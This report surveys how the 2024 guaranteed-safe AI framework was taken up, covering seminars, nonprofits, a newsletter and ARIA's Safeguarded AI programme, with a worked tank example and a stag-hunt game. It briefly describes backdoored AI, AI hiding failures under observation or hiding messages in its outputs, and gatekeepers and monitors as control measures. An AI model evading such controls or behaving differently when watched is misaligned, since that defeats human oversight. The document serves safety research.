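# Who took up the guaranteed-safe AI framework after 2024

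## What the 2024 paper proposed and what counts as taking it up

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system may act only if there is a checkable, quantitative guarantee that its actions will stay within acceptable limits. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, often by setting an upper limit on the probability of some harm. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and fourteen other researchers named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that first appeared in May 2024.

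The ambition comes from older branches of engineering. Designers of microchips and aircraft controllers have long used formal verification, which means proving by machine-checked deduction that a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's seventeen authors, used bridges as her example. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said that roughly a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas a civil engineer today can put the chance of a particular bridge failing in the next decade at less than one in a million, provided nobody loads it beyond a stated weight. A guarantee of this kind holds only under stated conditions, and most of the later argument about GS AI concerns whether anyone can write those conditions down for a capable AI system.

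### Seven agendas and a workshop

Dalrymple and his co-authors presented the three-part design as the common core of seven existing research agendas. Christian Szegedy wanted machines to translate informal mathematics and requirements into a formal language that a computer can check. Jeannette Wing had argued for extending formal methods from ordinary programs to AI systems, where many of the properties of interest are probabilistic. Sanjit Seshia's work on "verified AI" already called for a formal model of the system's environment as well as a model of the system itself. Stuart Russell had spent years on what he calls provably beneficial AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro wanted powerful systems to run only on hardware and software that requires a proof of compliance. Dalrymple planned to use AI to help build large, human-readable world models, then let a second AI act only through a gatekeeper,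 which blocks any output that lacks a valid guarantee. Bengio's plan was for an AI to consider many competing explanations of the world and avoid actions that a plausible explanation predicts would be harmful.

These people agree on the architecture but differ a good deal on how much certainty it can deliver. Omohundro's position is the most demanding. According to the notice for his talk in Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Provable AI Safety* (2024), the laws of physics and mathematical proof are the only two guaranteed principles for constraining powerful AI. Bengio accepts probabilities throughout his version.

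Some of them had tried to organise around the idea before. CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* describes a 2022 meeting on "provably safe and beneficial" AI, run by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell gave an overview talk, and another session covered formal methods. The participants were to propose a research agenda, and the US National Science Foundation was to use their report, and one from a related workshop on ethical design, to decide whether to fund a grant programme of up to $40 million over three years.

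The immediate origin of the 2024 paper was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, worked at FAR.AI, an organisation that incubates new AI safety agendas. He told the podcast that Dalrymple, Tegmark, Bengio and others met at the summit and noticed how similar their plans had become. FAR.AI then hosted a workshop in Berkeley on 19 April 2024, and the paper went online three weeks later. FAR.AI's page, *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024), describes the participants as scientists who had "independently converged" on the approach. Goldhaber more cautiously said "almost independently or to some extent independently". Researchers who read one another's work and meet at the same events are unlikely to be fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the design than FAR.AI's wording suggests.

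### Why they thought testing insufficient

The usual way to find out whether an AI model is safe is to train it, test it on many inputs, and correct what goes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues think this isn't enough for how much people will rely on it, partly for statistical reasons. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble what the system will meet in use.

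Ammann gave two reasons why tests may not show how an AI system will behave once deployed. First, the system may behave differently under test. It could have a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that testers are very unlikely to hit by chance, or it could actively hide its failures while someone is watching. Second, deploying a powerful system changes the world and creates situations that nobody had in mind when the tests were written. The more capable the system, the faster this happens.

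Some specialists outside this circle also hold that testing is insufficient on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take this view in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, starting from the classical methods for assuring computer-based systems that pose significant risks. Their agreement is useful corroboration because safety engineers reached the same view about ordinary software long before anyone worried about deceptive AI. It doesn't support the proposed solution, though, because a person can accept that testing falls short and still doubt that a world model, a specification and a verifier can fill the gap.

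Goldhaber called evaluations very valuable, but he also asked for an affirmative case, meaning a theoretical reason to believe that a given system in a given setting will fail no more often than a stated rate.

### How the three components fit together

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a GS AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier jointly produce. The definition allows several world models, or a probability distribution over them, and it allows the same for specifications.

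The world model has to represent what could follow from each action the system might take. It doesn't have to describe the whole world, and how much detail it needs depends on the harm in question and where the system will work. It also has to represent what its makers don't know. This includes risks with known odds, such as a component that fails once in ten thousand hours, and uncertainties to which nobody can assign odds. In the second case, the guarantee has to hold for every possibility left open.

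This world model is separate from any representation of the world that the AI's own network may contain. The AI that proposes actions can stay a black box, but the model used to judge its proposals should ideally be one that a human expert can read and criticise. The distinction is easy to miss. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said in his introduction that he had misunderstood important parts of the framework until about half an hour into the interview.

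The safety specification is written in the terms of the world model. Checking a rule about consequences requires a world model, because whether an output breaks the rule depends on what happens after the output leaves the machine. Such a rule may require the system to stay within agreed communication channels, never copy itself to outside computers, or keep the pressure in a pipe below some figure. A rule about outputs alone, such as a ban on printing certain words, needs no world model because anyone can check it by looking at the output. Developers use a reward in training to give the system something to pursue, whereas the specification defines what the system must not bring about, whatever else it is pursuing.

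The verifier takes a proposed action, or a whole policy for choosing actions, and tries to establish that it meets the specification. In symbols, let π be the policy, M the world model, S the set of acceptable histories and ε the risk that people have agreed to tolerate. The verifier must show that

P(history falls outside S, given M and π) ≤ ε

and, if there are several candidate models, that this holds for each of them. Computing the probability directly is often hopeless, so the verifier commonly works with a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but cheap to check, and whose validity implies the guarantee. This division of labour is one reason the 2024 authors thought the time was right. AI systems are fertile and unreliable. If a small, trustworthy program can check a certificate, then it doesn't matter that an untrustworthy one found it.

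World models and specifications lack this protection. An AI can help write them too, and would probably have to for any complicated domain, but no short calculation can show that a model matches reality, so the plan relies on people to audit what the AI has written.

Ammann compared GS AI with older proposals to "box" an AI, for instance by allowing it only to answer questions. A boxed AI can still do harm by persuading the people it talks to. GS AI restricts which outputs get through. Its three components form a gate, and a proposal passes only if the verifier finds that the chance of harm is below the threshold. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, likewise describes an intermediary that sits between human users and a potentially dangerous system and lets only provably safe actions through. Some of the seventeen would add a monitor that keeps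 comparing the world with the model's predictions after deployment and hands control to a more conservative backup when the two diverge.

Labenz sketched how the scheme would apply to a self-driving car, and Goldhaber accepted the sketch. A neural network takes in camera images and proposes how to steer and accelerate. The world model is Newtonian physics applied to the surrounding objects, the specification limits collisions and violent changes of speed, and the verifier computes where the proposed manoeuvre leads over the next few moments. If the result breaks a limit, the car slows down or pulls over. Goldhaber then pointed out that the specification is hard to write. A car should almost never cross a double yellow line, except when someone is standing in the road and crossing is the only way round. Ignoring such exceptions is dangerous, but there is no obvious end to listing them.

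### A complete example: the overflowing tank

A small example shows how every part of the framework works, and checking it takes only arithmetic. An AI controller operates the valves of a water tank whose level ranges from 0 to 10 and starts at 1. Under the controller's policy, the level rises one unit with probability 1/3 and falls one unit with probability 2/3 each minute. The tank overflows at 10, and once it is empty it stays empty.

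Those rules are the world model, and they already include the controller's behaviour. The safety specification is that, starting from level 1, the probability that the tank ever overflows must be at most 1 in 500.

The certificate is a function that gives each level x a danger score:

V(x) = 2^(x − 10)

The score doubles with every unit of water. It is 1/1024 for an empty tank, 1/512 at level 1, 1/2 at level 9 and 1 at the overflow.

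The check is to confirm that the score is never negative, that it reaches 1 at the overflow, and that from no level does it rise on average. Only the last of these takes any work. From any level between 1 and 9, the average score one minute later is

(1/3) · 2^(x − 9) + (2/3) · 2^(x − 11) = (2/3) · 2^(x − 10) + (1/3) · 2^(x − 10) = 2^(x − 10)

which is the score the tank had before. An empty tank stays empty and keeps its score, and an overflowed one can be left at 10 for bookkeeping. So the average score never rises. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale.

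Across a very large number of such tanks, all starting at level 1, the average score starts at V(1) = 2^(−9), or 1/512, and is no higher after any number of minutes. Each tank that has overflowed scores 1 and no tank scores less than 0, so at most 1/512 of the tanks can have overflowed. Since this holds after any number of minutes, the probability of ever overflowing is at most 1/512, about 0.2%. That is below 1 in 500, so the gatekeeper lets the controller run.

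In a case this small the exact answer is available for comparison. Sooner or later every tank either empties or overflows. Call the overflow probability p. The average score has stayed at 1/512 throughout, so at the end

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 1/1024 = 1/512

which gives p = 1/1023, just under 0.1%. The certificate overstated the risk by a factor of about two.

This overstatement could lead the gatekeeper to refuse a safe controller. If the specification had demanded 1 in 1,000, the tank would have met it, but the certificate would not have proved it. A sharper certificate, (2^x − 1)/1023, would have. A refusal therefore means only that no adequate proof is available. How often a realistic system would refuse safe controllers, and how much useful work that would block, depends on how good people and machines become at finding certificates. Researchers now train neural networks to look for certificates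 for controllers far more complicated than the tank's.

The proof requires only the same short calculation at nine levels, whereas testing would require about 1,500 complete runs without an overflow to support the 1 in 500 claim at 95% confidence. Even this tank, which is twice as safe as required, would have less than a one-in-four chance of completing 1,500 runs without an overflow.

The proof is about the model, which depends on what the engineer knows about the tank. Suppose the engineer knows only that the probability r of the level rising is never more than 1/3. The score does not rise on average as long as 2r + (1 − r)/2 ≤ 1, which simplifies to r ≤ 1/3. The same certificate therefore covers every tank with r at or below 1/3, even if r changes from minute to minute. The guarantee thus holds over a set of world models, which is how the framework handles uncertainty about the right model.

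Suppose that a valve sticks and the level rises half the time. The tank then overflows from level 1 with probability 1/10, about fifty times the bound. The proof is still valid, but its model no longer matches the tank. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states explicitly that any guarantee it offers holds relative to the world model, and the word "guaranteed" in the name is easy to misread without that qualification. Ammann replied to this concern that black-box methods also rest on assumptions, and that GS AI at least states them openly, so outsiders can challenge them. That seems right about the tank, where the assumption fits in one sentence, but whether it holds when the model has to include people and institutions has been disputed ever since.

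### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues gave each component of the framework its own scale rather than drawing a single line between guaranteed and unguaranteed systems. A higher level would bring more confidence if someone reached it, but the scales don't rank levels by tractability. Ammann described an inherent trade-off between confidence and tractability.

The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a learned system generates probabilistic models of cause and effect, and people can test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists already trust. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires formal proof that the models are sound simplifications of basic physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead guarantees safety in every possible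 world, which is hard to imagine for any system that does much.

In the framework, specifications range from level 0 to 7 and verifiers from level 0 to 10. A verifier that proves a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. If nobody can find such a bound, the framework still allows weaker results, such as a proof that the system comes to satisfy its specification as it gets more data or computing power.

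The scales are independent, and a high mark on one can't make up for a low mark on another. The tank's verifier scores 9 whether a team of hydraulic engineers measured the odds or somebody made them up. A project that advertises formal proof may therefore have done very well on the verifier but hardly begun on the world model, which ties the proof to the world. Labenz, who was sympathetic to the framework, thought that general-purpose world models and specifications were still open research problems, and that even a best effort at GS AI in 2024 could not have ensured that nothing major would go wrong. He understood Ammann and Goldhaber to see the framework as one part of a wider risk-management portfolio.

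### Four degrees of uptake

The proposal has three components and three scales, so it can be taken up in part, and the word "adoption" doesn't show how much of it was. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 100 people work full-time on the agenda, and lists among its outputs both a benchmark for planning by AI agents and a piece on beliefs about formal methods and AI safety. Both may be worthwhile, but they take up very different amounts of the GS AI framework. Four degrees of uptake are enough to distinguish such cases.

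The lowest level of uptake is discussing the framework. Seminars, position papers, endorsements and research agendas all count as discussion, no matter how distinguished the people or how large the audience. In the tank example, this means someone has explained why a proof would be better than a test.

The next way to take up the framework is to build one component, either a language for writing world models, a method for drawing up specifications, or a program that finds certificates. Such work can be mistaken for the whole framework, because verifying anything requires a model and a property to verify. Almost every paper on verification therefore contains all three parts in miniature, as the tank example does. To classify a paper, we have to judge whether the other two parts are serious. If the researchers picked a textbook model and a convenient property to show off their prover, their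 work counts only as building a verifier.

A working system that joins all three needs an AI that proposes actions, a world model of a real setting that predicts their effects, a specification that somebody cares about to set the limit, and a gatekeeper that blocks any action without a valid guarantee. The system may run in a laboratory or a simulation. For the tank, this would be control software that takes valve plans from an AI, uses measurements of the actual inflow, and rejects any plan it can't certify.

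The highest degree of uptake is deploying that system outside a research project, where it controls real equipment or affects real people, with the gate blocking uncertified actions. If the operators let uncertified actions through whenever the verifier is slow or a refusal is inconvenient, the guarantee no longer covers what the system does.

These degrees measure how much of the design is present, and the levels of rigour measure how well each part is done. A project that joined all three components at a low level of rigour, with a black-box simulator and a loose specification, would still be closer to the 2024 design than one that built only an excellent prover, though it would not necessarily be safer.

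Neither measure shows that the 2024 paper caused anything. Goldhaber thought leading self-driving companies were already doing versions of this, and they can hardly have got it from a position paper published the same year. The seven agendas were also already under way before the Berkeley workshop, so when one of the seventeen continues a plan that predates the paper, that advances the design without necessarily extending its influence on other people. A newcomer who cites the framework and builds to it is better evidence of influence, even if what they build is small.

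## The seminars and nonprofits that formed around the framework

Volunteers and small nonprofits did most of the early organising around GS AI, and some of them began before *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* went online in May 2024. Orpheus Lummis, who runs AI safety events in Montréal, started a monthly online seminar that April called the Provable AI Safety Seminars. By the middle of the year he had renamed it the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars. Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024) explains that the new name had recently become established and better suited the broad field he wanted to discuss. The paper gave an existing group a name and a common reference, and Lummis's seminars became the longest-running activity under that name.

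### A monthly seminar

Each hour-long session is half presentation and half discussion, and the recording goes on YouTube. In *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, Lummis (2024) counted eight talks, about 230 subscribers and about 490 sign-ups for the first year, despite a two-month break after the main organiser had an accident. The recordings had about 900 views and 76 hours of watch time, or roughly five minutes per view. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, gave the series about $6,000 for six months.

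Sign-ups overstate the seminars' audience. The registration site lists 99 people as having attended Yoshua Bengio's talk, according to the notice for Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, and 68 as having attended Steve Omohundro's. In a later funding request, Lummis estimated 15 to 25 live participants. The site's figures are in line with that year's average of about 61 sign-ups per talk, so they probably count everyone who registered, whether or not they came.

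Volunteers ran the series in 2025. Lummis's nonprofit, by then called Horizon Omega, reported six talks, 249 sign-ups and 289 subscribers in its *HΩ 2025 Review*. The subscriber list had grown by a quarter, but sign-ups per talk had dropped by about a third, to 42. The seminars were billed as monthly, but the archive of the guaranteed-safe-ai mailing list shows a session in January and no other until July.

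For the 2026 seminars, Lummis asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support. Without funding, the seminars would continue sporadically and without commitments. With $10,000, he would commit to one a month, and most of the money would pay for his time. With $30,000, he would add networking sessions, a debate, a curated website and a part-time second organiser. He had raised no money in the previous twelve months. One supporter, a scientist who had moved into AI safety from another field, wrote that other AI safety talk series and training programmes under-represented the approach.

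Horizon Omega later announced that it had secured funding for the 2026 seminars and thanked the crowdfunding contributors, but gave no total. It had promised sporadic sessions even if it raised $0, so the announcement suggests that donations reached at least the $10,000 version. The series was still running in mid-2026. Lummis (2026) announced in *GSAI Seminar May 2026* that Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois would speak on 14 May, and the registration site lists 54 people for his talk. In June, registration was open for a talk by Royce Moon of Enclave Intelligence.

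### What the speakers offered

The table sorts sixteen talks by how much of the GS AI design each offered. It includes all fourteen talks from 2024 and 2025 and the two from 2026 just mentioned. The labels are based mainly on titles and abstracts, and a few are debatable.

| Year | Speaker | Subject | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Rafael Kaufmann | A distributed, planet-wide safety system | Whole system, proposed |
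| 2024 | Justice Sefas | Gatekeepers for reinforcement learning | Component: gatekeeper |
| 2024 | Roman Soletskyi | Global properties of neural networks | Component: verifier |
| 2024 | Steve Omohundro | Safety from physics and proof | Whole system, proposed |
| 2024 | Evan Miyazono | Proving narrow AI outputs safe | Whole system, proposed |
| 2024 | Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Épiphanie Gédéon | AI systems written as plain code | Loosely related |
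| 2024 | Yoshua Bengio | Bayesian oracles and safety bounds | Component: bounds on risk |
| 2024 | Louis Jaburi | Compact proofs of a model's performance | Loosely related |
| 2025 | Agustín Martinez Suñé | Formal planning for language-model agents | Component: world model |
| 2025 | Tan Zhi-Xuan | Inferring people's goals from their actions | Component: specification |
| 2025 | GasStationManager | Coding AIs that don't hallucinate | Component: verifier |
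| 2025 | Jobst Heitzig | AI that promotes long-term human power | Loosely related |
| 2025 | Clark Barrett | AI combined with automated reasoning | Component: verifier |
| 2025 | Benjamin Plaut | Learning safely by asking for help | Loosely related |
| 2026 | Gagandeep Singh | Certifying language models | Component: verifier |
| 2026 | Royce Moon | Verified containment of AI agents | Component: gatekeeper |

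Nine of the sixteen talks presented a component, and six of those nine were about the verifier or the gatekeeper. Only Suñé's talk was mainly about a language for world models, and only Tan's was mainly about where specifications come from. The three talks about a whole system were all proposals, given in 2024. No speaker on the list seems to have presented a complete working system, as one would expect if people find it easier to make progress on proofs than on world models.

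Moon's talk shows how strong a guarantee can be without a model of the world. Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Containment Verification* explains that he verifies the software through which an AI acts, not the AI itself. His model treats the AI as an oracle that may attempt any action of the permitted types. The proof covers everything the oracle could attempt, so it holds even if the AI is superintelligent or hostile. But the guarantee ends at what he calls the modelled action boundary, and a world model would be needed to assess whether an action that the software lets through has bad effects later. Singh's verifiers, described in Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, instead certify properties of a language model's behaviour, such as whether it writes secure code or how likely a conversation is to turn catastrophic.

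Omohundro, Bengio, Tan and Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gave four of the sixteen talks. The other twelve show interest beyond the original group, although an invitation to speak doesn't show that the framework shaped the speaker's work. In *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2025*, Lummis invited anyone to speak whose work related to formal verification, AI safety guarantees or "any aspect" of GS AI.

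Critics of the framework mostly stayed out of these seminars and nonprofits. Lummis planned sessions on debate and criticism for the second half of 2024, then a moderated debate between critics and proponents for 2025, with a written dialogue to follow. The debate doesn't appear to have taken place, since Horizon Omega's review of 2025 doesn't mention one. In its funding request for 2026, only the $30,000 version would have paid for the debate. At the request of collaborators, Horizon Omega did help run a separate workshop, Limits to Control, at the University of Louisville in June 2025. Its participants, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, signed a statement arguing that reliable control of fully autonomous AI eventually becomes impossible in principle.

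### Workshops and a summit

FAR.AI contributed mostly by hosting events. After the Berkeley workshop, it included GS AI as a topic at its Vienna Alignment Workshop in July 2024, according to its *Past Events* page.

The largest publicly recorded gathering under the GS AI name was the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, held in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025. Ben Goldhaber and Nora Ammann organised it with Evan Miyazono, who runs the nonprofit Atlas Computing. Researchers, funders and people from industry met to identify what was holding the approach back. Nine people were scheduled to give presentations, and all but two of them, Luke Ong and Dawn Song, had co-written the 2024 paper, published ten months earlier. The organisers said they were looking into a second event for that autumn.

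### Atlas Computing

Atlas Computing is the best-documented organisation in this group, because Miyazono sends out regular updates and the nonprofit keeps public accounts. It was founded in October 2023, seven months before the paper. It launched with two staff and nearly $1 million, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the technology group Protocol Labs (Miyazono, 2024, *Announcing Atlas Computing*). It aimed to build prototypes and gather a community around David Dalrymple's programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research.

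Atlas Computing's early goals were mostly about persuasion. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2024) aimed to hold a 200-person conference on AI architectures with provable safety properties and to convince the US standards institute, NIST, that such architectures belonged among its approaches. He also wanted at least one government official to support training more people in both AI and formal verification.

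Atlas's most relevant later project was a tool for writing specifications. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* describes it as a way to generate, review and validate formal specifications for computer code. In *Atlas Computing updates* (2025), Miyazono wrote that he had hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant and planned to start with ordinary-language descriptions of cryptography. This was a sensible choice of component, because specifications are harder to check than proofs and few others in the GS AI circle were working on them. But it was only one component, and the tool handled only code, for which requirements are easier to specify than for an AI acting among people.

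By February 2026 Atlas had changed its strategy. Miyazono announced in *Atlas Computing updates* (2026) that Atlas would set up organisations to deal with neglected obstacles to an "AI Resilient" future, in fields such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and the protection of model weights. Atlas also contributed to CSLib, a project to express undergraduate computer science in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Neither activity requires the framework's three-part design.

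Atlas Computing was still active in the spring of 2026 but short of money. Its public accounts showed $2.07 million raised in total and $167,000 in hand, enough for about five months at its estimated annual budget of $423,000. Its listed projects included a June 2026 event on formal methods and AI.

### The Beneficial AI Foundation

Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, works on formal verification through the Beneficial AI Foundation, which also paid for the San Francisco summit. Helia, who advertised a research post at the foundation for $70,000 to $180,000 a year, explicitly tied the work to the paper. The core idea in the advertisement was to avoid deploying untrusted neural networks. An AI would instead write ordinary code that does what the network has learned to do, along with a proof that the code is correct, and people would run that code. The 2024 framework is less strict,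 since it allows a black-box AI behind a gatekeeper.

So far, the foundation has produced tools for verifying software. One of them, VeriLib, displays verified programs along with any unproved assumptions their proofs rely on. At a workshop in Paris in April 2026, the foundation, the messaging service Signal and the nonprofit behind Lean announced Signal Shot, an attempt to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it. More than 100 million people rely on Signal, according to De Moura (2026) in *Lean*.

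In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) explained that people write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. One strand of the project proves that the protocol is secure against a mathematical model of an attacker, another proves that individual functions in the code do what they should, and a later stage is meant to connect the two. This is close to the 2024 paper's division of labour between finding a proof and checking it, and the attacker model is a modest world model. But the project is verifying a messaging app, and it uses AI only as a tool for doing so. By the measure used here, the foundation is building a verifier. The project was clearly active, since five colleagues presented parts of the work with Tegmark in Paris and it was calling for outside help with specifications and proofs.

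AI's ability to write verified code still varies by language. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Tegmark reported that when people supplied only the specification, AI models produced working, verified code in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He expected these figures to improve quickly.

### A newsletter that changed its name

Quinn Dougherty, a specialist in formal verification, started the newsletter *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* in July 2024. Omohundro suggested the name and Goldhaber reviewed the first issue. Dougherty had spent several years telling people that formal verification was not the answer to AI safety. In *July 2024 Welcome Edition*, Dougherty (2024) explained that GS AI attracted him because its supporters treated safety as a matter of degree, as in the "Swiss cheese" model, where several imperfect layers of protection cover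 one another's holes. He also wanted somebody to turn the position papers into a roadmap with headcount estimates, and he thanked Atlas for beginning one. Neel Nanda, who had a grant budget through Manifund, told Dougherty that he was pessimistic about GS AI and unlikely to fund work in the area.

Dougherty meant the newsletter to be monthly, but by the end of 2024 an issue covered two months, and one in 2025 covered July to October. For the November and December 2025 issue, he dropped the GS AI name and changed the title to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* He still liked the 2024 paper, but he considered it "very scifi" and saw more value in easier, less controversial work that nobody was doing by default. He also still believed in the Swiss cheese model of layered protection, which had drawn him to the framework eighteen months before, but he objected that the word "guarantee" didn't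 suggest it and pointed readers towards something more absolute.

By then, a funder Dougherty didn't name had given him a grant for communications and strategy on securing AI with formal methods. In the January to March 2026 issue, he narrowed the newsletter's subject further, to applications in AI security, because he could no longer keep up with everything people were writing about generating verified programs. He later invited others to compete with the newsletter or take it over.

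### The size of the community

A few people account for much of the activity. Lummis, Dougherty and Miyazono started twenty of the thirty conversations on the shared mailing list between late October 2024 and mid-September 2025. The list was in use, with 219 conversations in all, but much of the traffic was invitations and announcements. The same people also appear in several of the organisations. Miyazono spoke at the seminar and helped organise the summit, and two people from CSLib, Barrett and Atlas's Alexandre Rademaker, are among Signal Shot's collaborators.

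Probably a few hundred people follow GS AI, a couple of dozen attend discussions of it, and even fewer are paid by these bodies to work on it. Their funding is also small. The seminar's largest funding request was for $30,000. Atlas raised about $2 million in its first two and a half years, which is a few per cent of the £59 million that ARIA set aside for Dalrymple's programme.

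## Safeguarded AI as first designed

Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple ran at ARIA, is the largest known attempt to build all three components of GS AI and combine them. He published its thesis, the document setting out its aims and reasoning, in February 2024, three months before *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* went online, so the programme is not evidence that the paper influenced ARIA. It is better evidence of how Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, expected the design to work in practice, because a funder has to decide who will build each part, by when and for how much.

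In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) aimed to finish with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or planning clinical trials. The AI would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He wanted the guarantee to cover an infinite family of starting conditions. He argued that tests couldn't come close to that coverage, partly because users build programs that call a model repeatedly, which multiplies the untested situations.

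### From a world model to a running controller

Experts in a field, such as grid engineers, would first describe their system with help from AI assistants, which Dalrymple planned to make by fine-tuning existing frontier models. One assistant would discuss risks and benefits with the people affected and suggest changes to the safety specification. Others would question scientists, read papers or analyse measurements, and suggest changes to the world model. People would review every change in a version-control system, as programmers review one another's code. Dalrymple limited the assistants to roughly human-level ability, presumably because they talk to people directly and a much more capable one could mislead them.

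He gave a sample specification. For each way the unknowns might turn out, the world model runs once with the AI in control and once with a controller that does nothing. The requirement is

P(someone comes to harm under the AI who would not have if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

Under this rule, one extra victim counts as a failure however many people the AI saves. The rule also depends heavily on what "nothing" means. If a power grid would black out without a controller, most of the people at risk would be harmed anyway, so even a poor controller might pass. In a later edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) added references to other researchers' ways of measuring harm and regret, so he probably didn't regard the formula as settled.

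A far more capable AI, possibly strongly superhuman, then looks for a solution. It would work inside a secure box because nobody would consider it safe to deploy. It has to train a controller for the task and find a certificate that the controller meets the specification. The training resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but it also pushes the controller towards a form that is easy to verify. If the verifier finds a situation in which the controller would break the specification, that situation can go back into the training as an extra example.

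In its call for machine-learning proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA wanted the certificate to show that the solution was unique as well as correct. A likely reason is that an AI free to choose among many valid controllers could hide a message or a flaw in its choice.

A small, formally verified proof checker either accepts the certificate or sends back an error message, in which case the AI tries again. Certificates come in many kinds, such as the tank's danger score or the record of a search that splits a hard problem into easier cases. Dalrymple wanted a single proof language to cover as many kinds as possible. The certificates would all support statements of the same general form: if condition A holds at one time, the probability that condition B holds at a later time lies between two stated limits.

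A controller passes the gatekeeper once its certificate is accepted. Dalrymple also used "gatekeeper" for the whole workflow. People still decide whether to deploy the controller, and they would use the proven risk figure to judge whether the benefits justify the risk. After deployment, a monitor would mainly check the assumptions the proof relies on, so in the tank example it should detect a stuck valve.

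Some systems have too many possible situations to verify in advance. For these, Dalrymple proposed checking each action just before it takes effect, with a backup controller ready to take over. Suppose the tank has a main controller that keeps the water high and a backup that shuts the inlet. An open inlet adds at most one unit a minute. At level 8, opening it leads at worst to level 9, where the backup can still prevent an overflow, so the verifier allows the action. At level 9, the same action could reach 10, so the verifier refuses and the backup takes over. The check a minute earlier established that the backup would work. The backup also takes over if the verifier runs out of time, so a slow verifier reduces performance but not safety.

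Dalrymple loosened the requirements for the verifier in the later edition of the thesis. He wasn't sure that an AI could find sound upper bounds on risk for complicated systems, so he also accepted certificates that record a randomised calculation. A checker can confirm that the calculation was run honestly, but the result may be guaranteed correct only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and a real gatekeeper has to decide before then. On the 2024 paper's scales, Dalrymple was now aiming for levels 7 to 9 out of 10 for the verifier and levels 2 to 4 out of 5 for the world model, which is still a high standard for something as complicated as a national grid.

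### Why ARIA wanted a consensus

Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would convince scientists around the world that people could build adequate defences against rogue AI within 15 years by using frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Scientists would also need to believe that these systems would yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Companies and governments might then agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and have a reason to keep the agreement.

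Dalrymple supported the argument with a two-player game. Each player either builds safely or races ahead with mainstream methods, and a player who races against a safe builder wins 95% of the time. In the game, mainstream AI has a 50% chance of an accident that destroys everything of value, compared with 0.6% for the safe design. The loser keeps 10% of the value if the winner's mainstream AI works as intended, and nearly all of it if the winner used the safe design, because safe builders would share the benefits. Dalrymple assumed that the safe route would take ten years and yield about 17% of the usual economic value during that time. The payoffs are below, with 1 for winning the race without an accident and 0 for an accident.

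| | Other player builds safely | Other player races |
|---|---|---|
| **Build safely** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Race** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by matching the other, whether that means building safely or racing, so either outcome is stable once both expect it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a player should build safely only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do the same, which is why consensus mattered so much to the plan. Dalrymple thought that people in 2024 expected the safe route to take about 30 years and yield about 3%. On those figures, neither player would want to cooperate.

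The result depends heavily on the 50% accident risk, which Dalrymple chose to express ignorance and did not derive from evidence. If the risk is below about 34% and his other figures stay the same, racing is the better choice whatever the other player does. His own sensitivity analysis, which uses a lower discount rate, also shows the game changing as the risk falls. In this model, someone who puts the risk at 10% would have no reason to wait for gatekeepers unless the gatekeepers arrived much sooner or earned much more than he assumed.

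ARIA's call for theory projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), described an even larger ambition. Researchers would combine models of every process that matters for protecting humanity from catastrophe. A global network of AI systems would then use the combined model to make sure that no AI, including the others in the network, pushed the risk above an agreed limit. In a talk also titled *Safeguarded AI*, which she gave while working on the programme, Ammann instead emphasised "strategic narrowness", which meant using frontier AI to build systems for particular fields. These narrow systems were the practical starting point, but a guarantee for one power grid covers very little of what the global network would have to model, and nobody had shown how to get from such guarantees to the network.

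### The budget and the timetable

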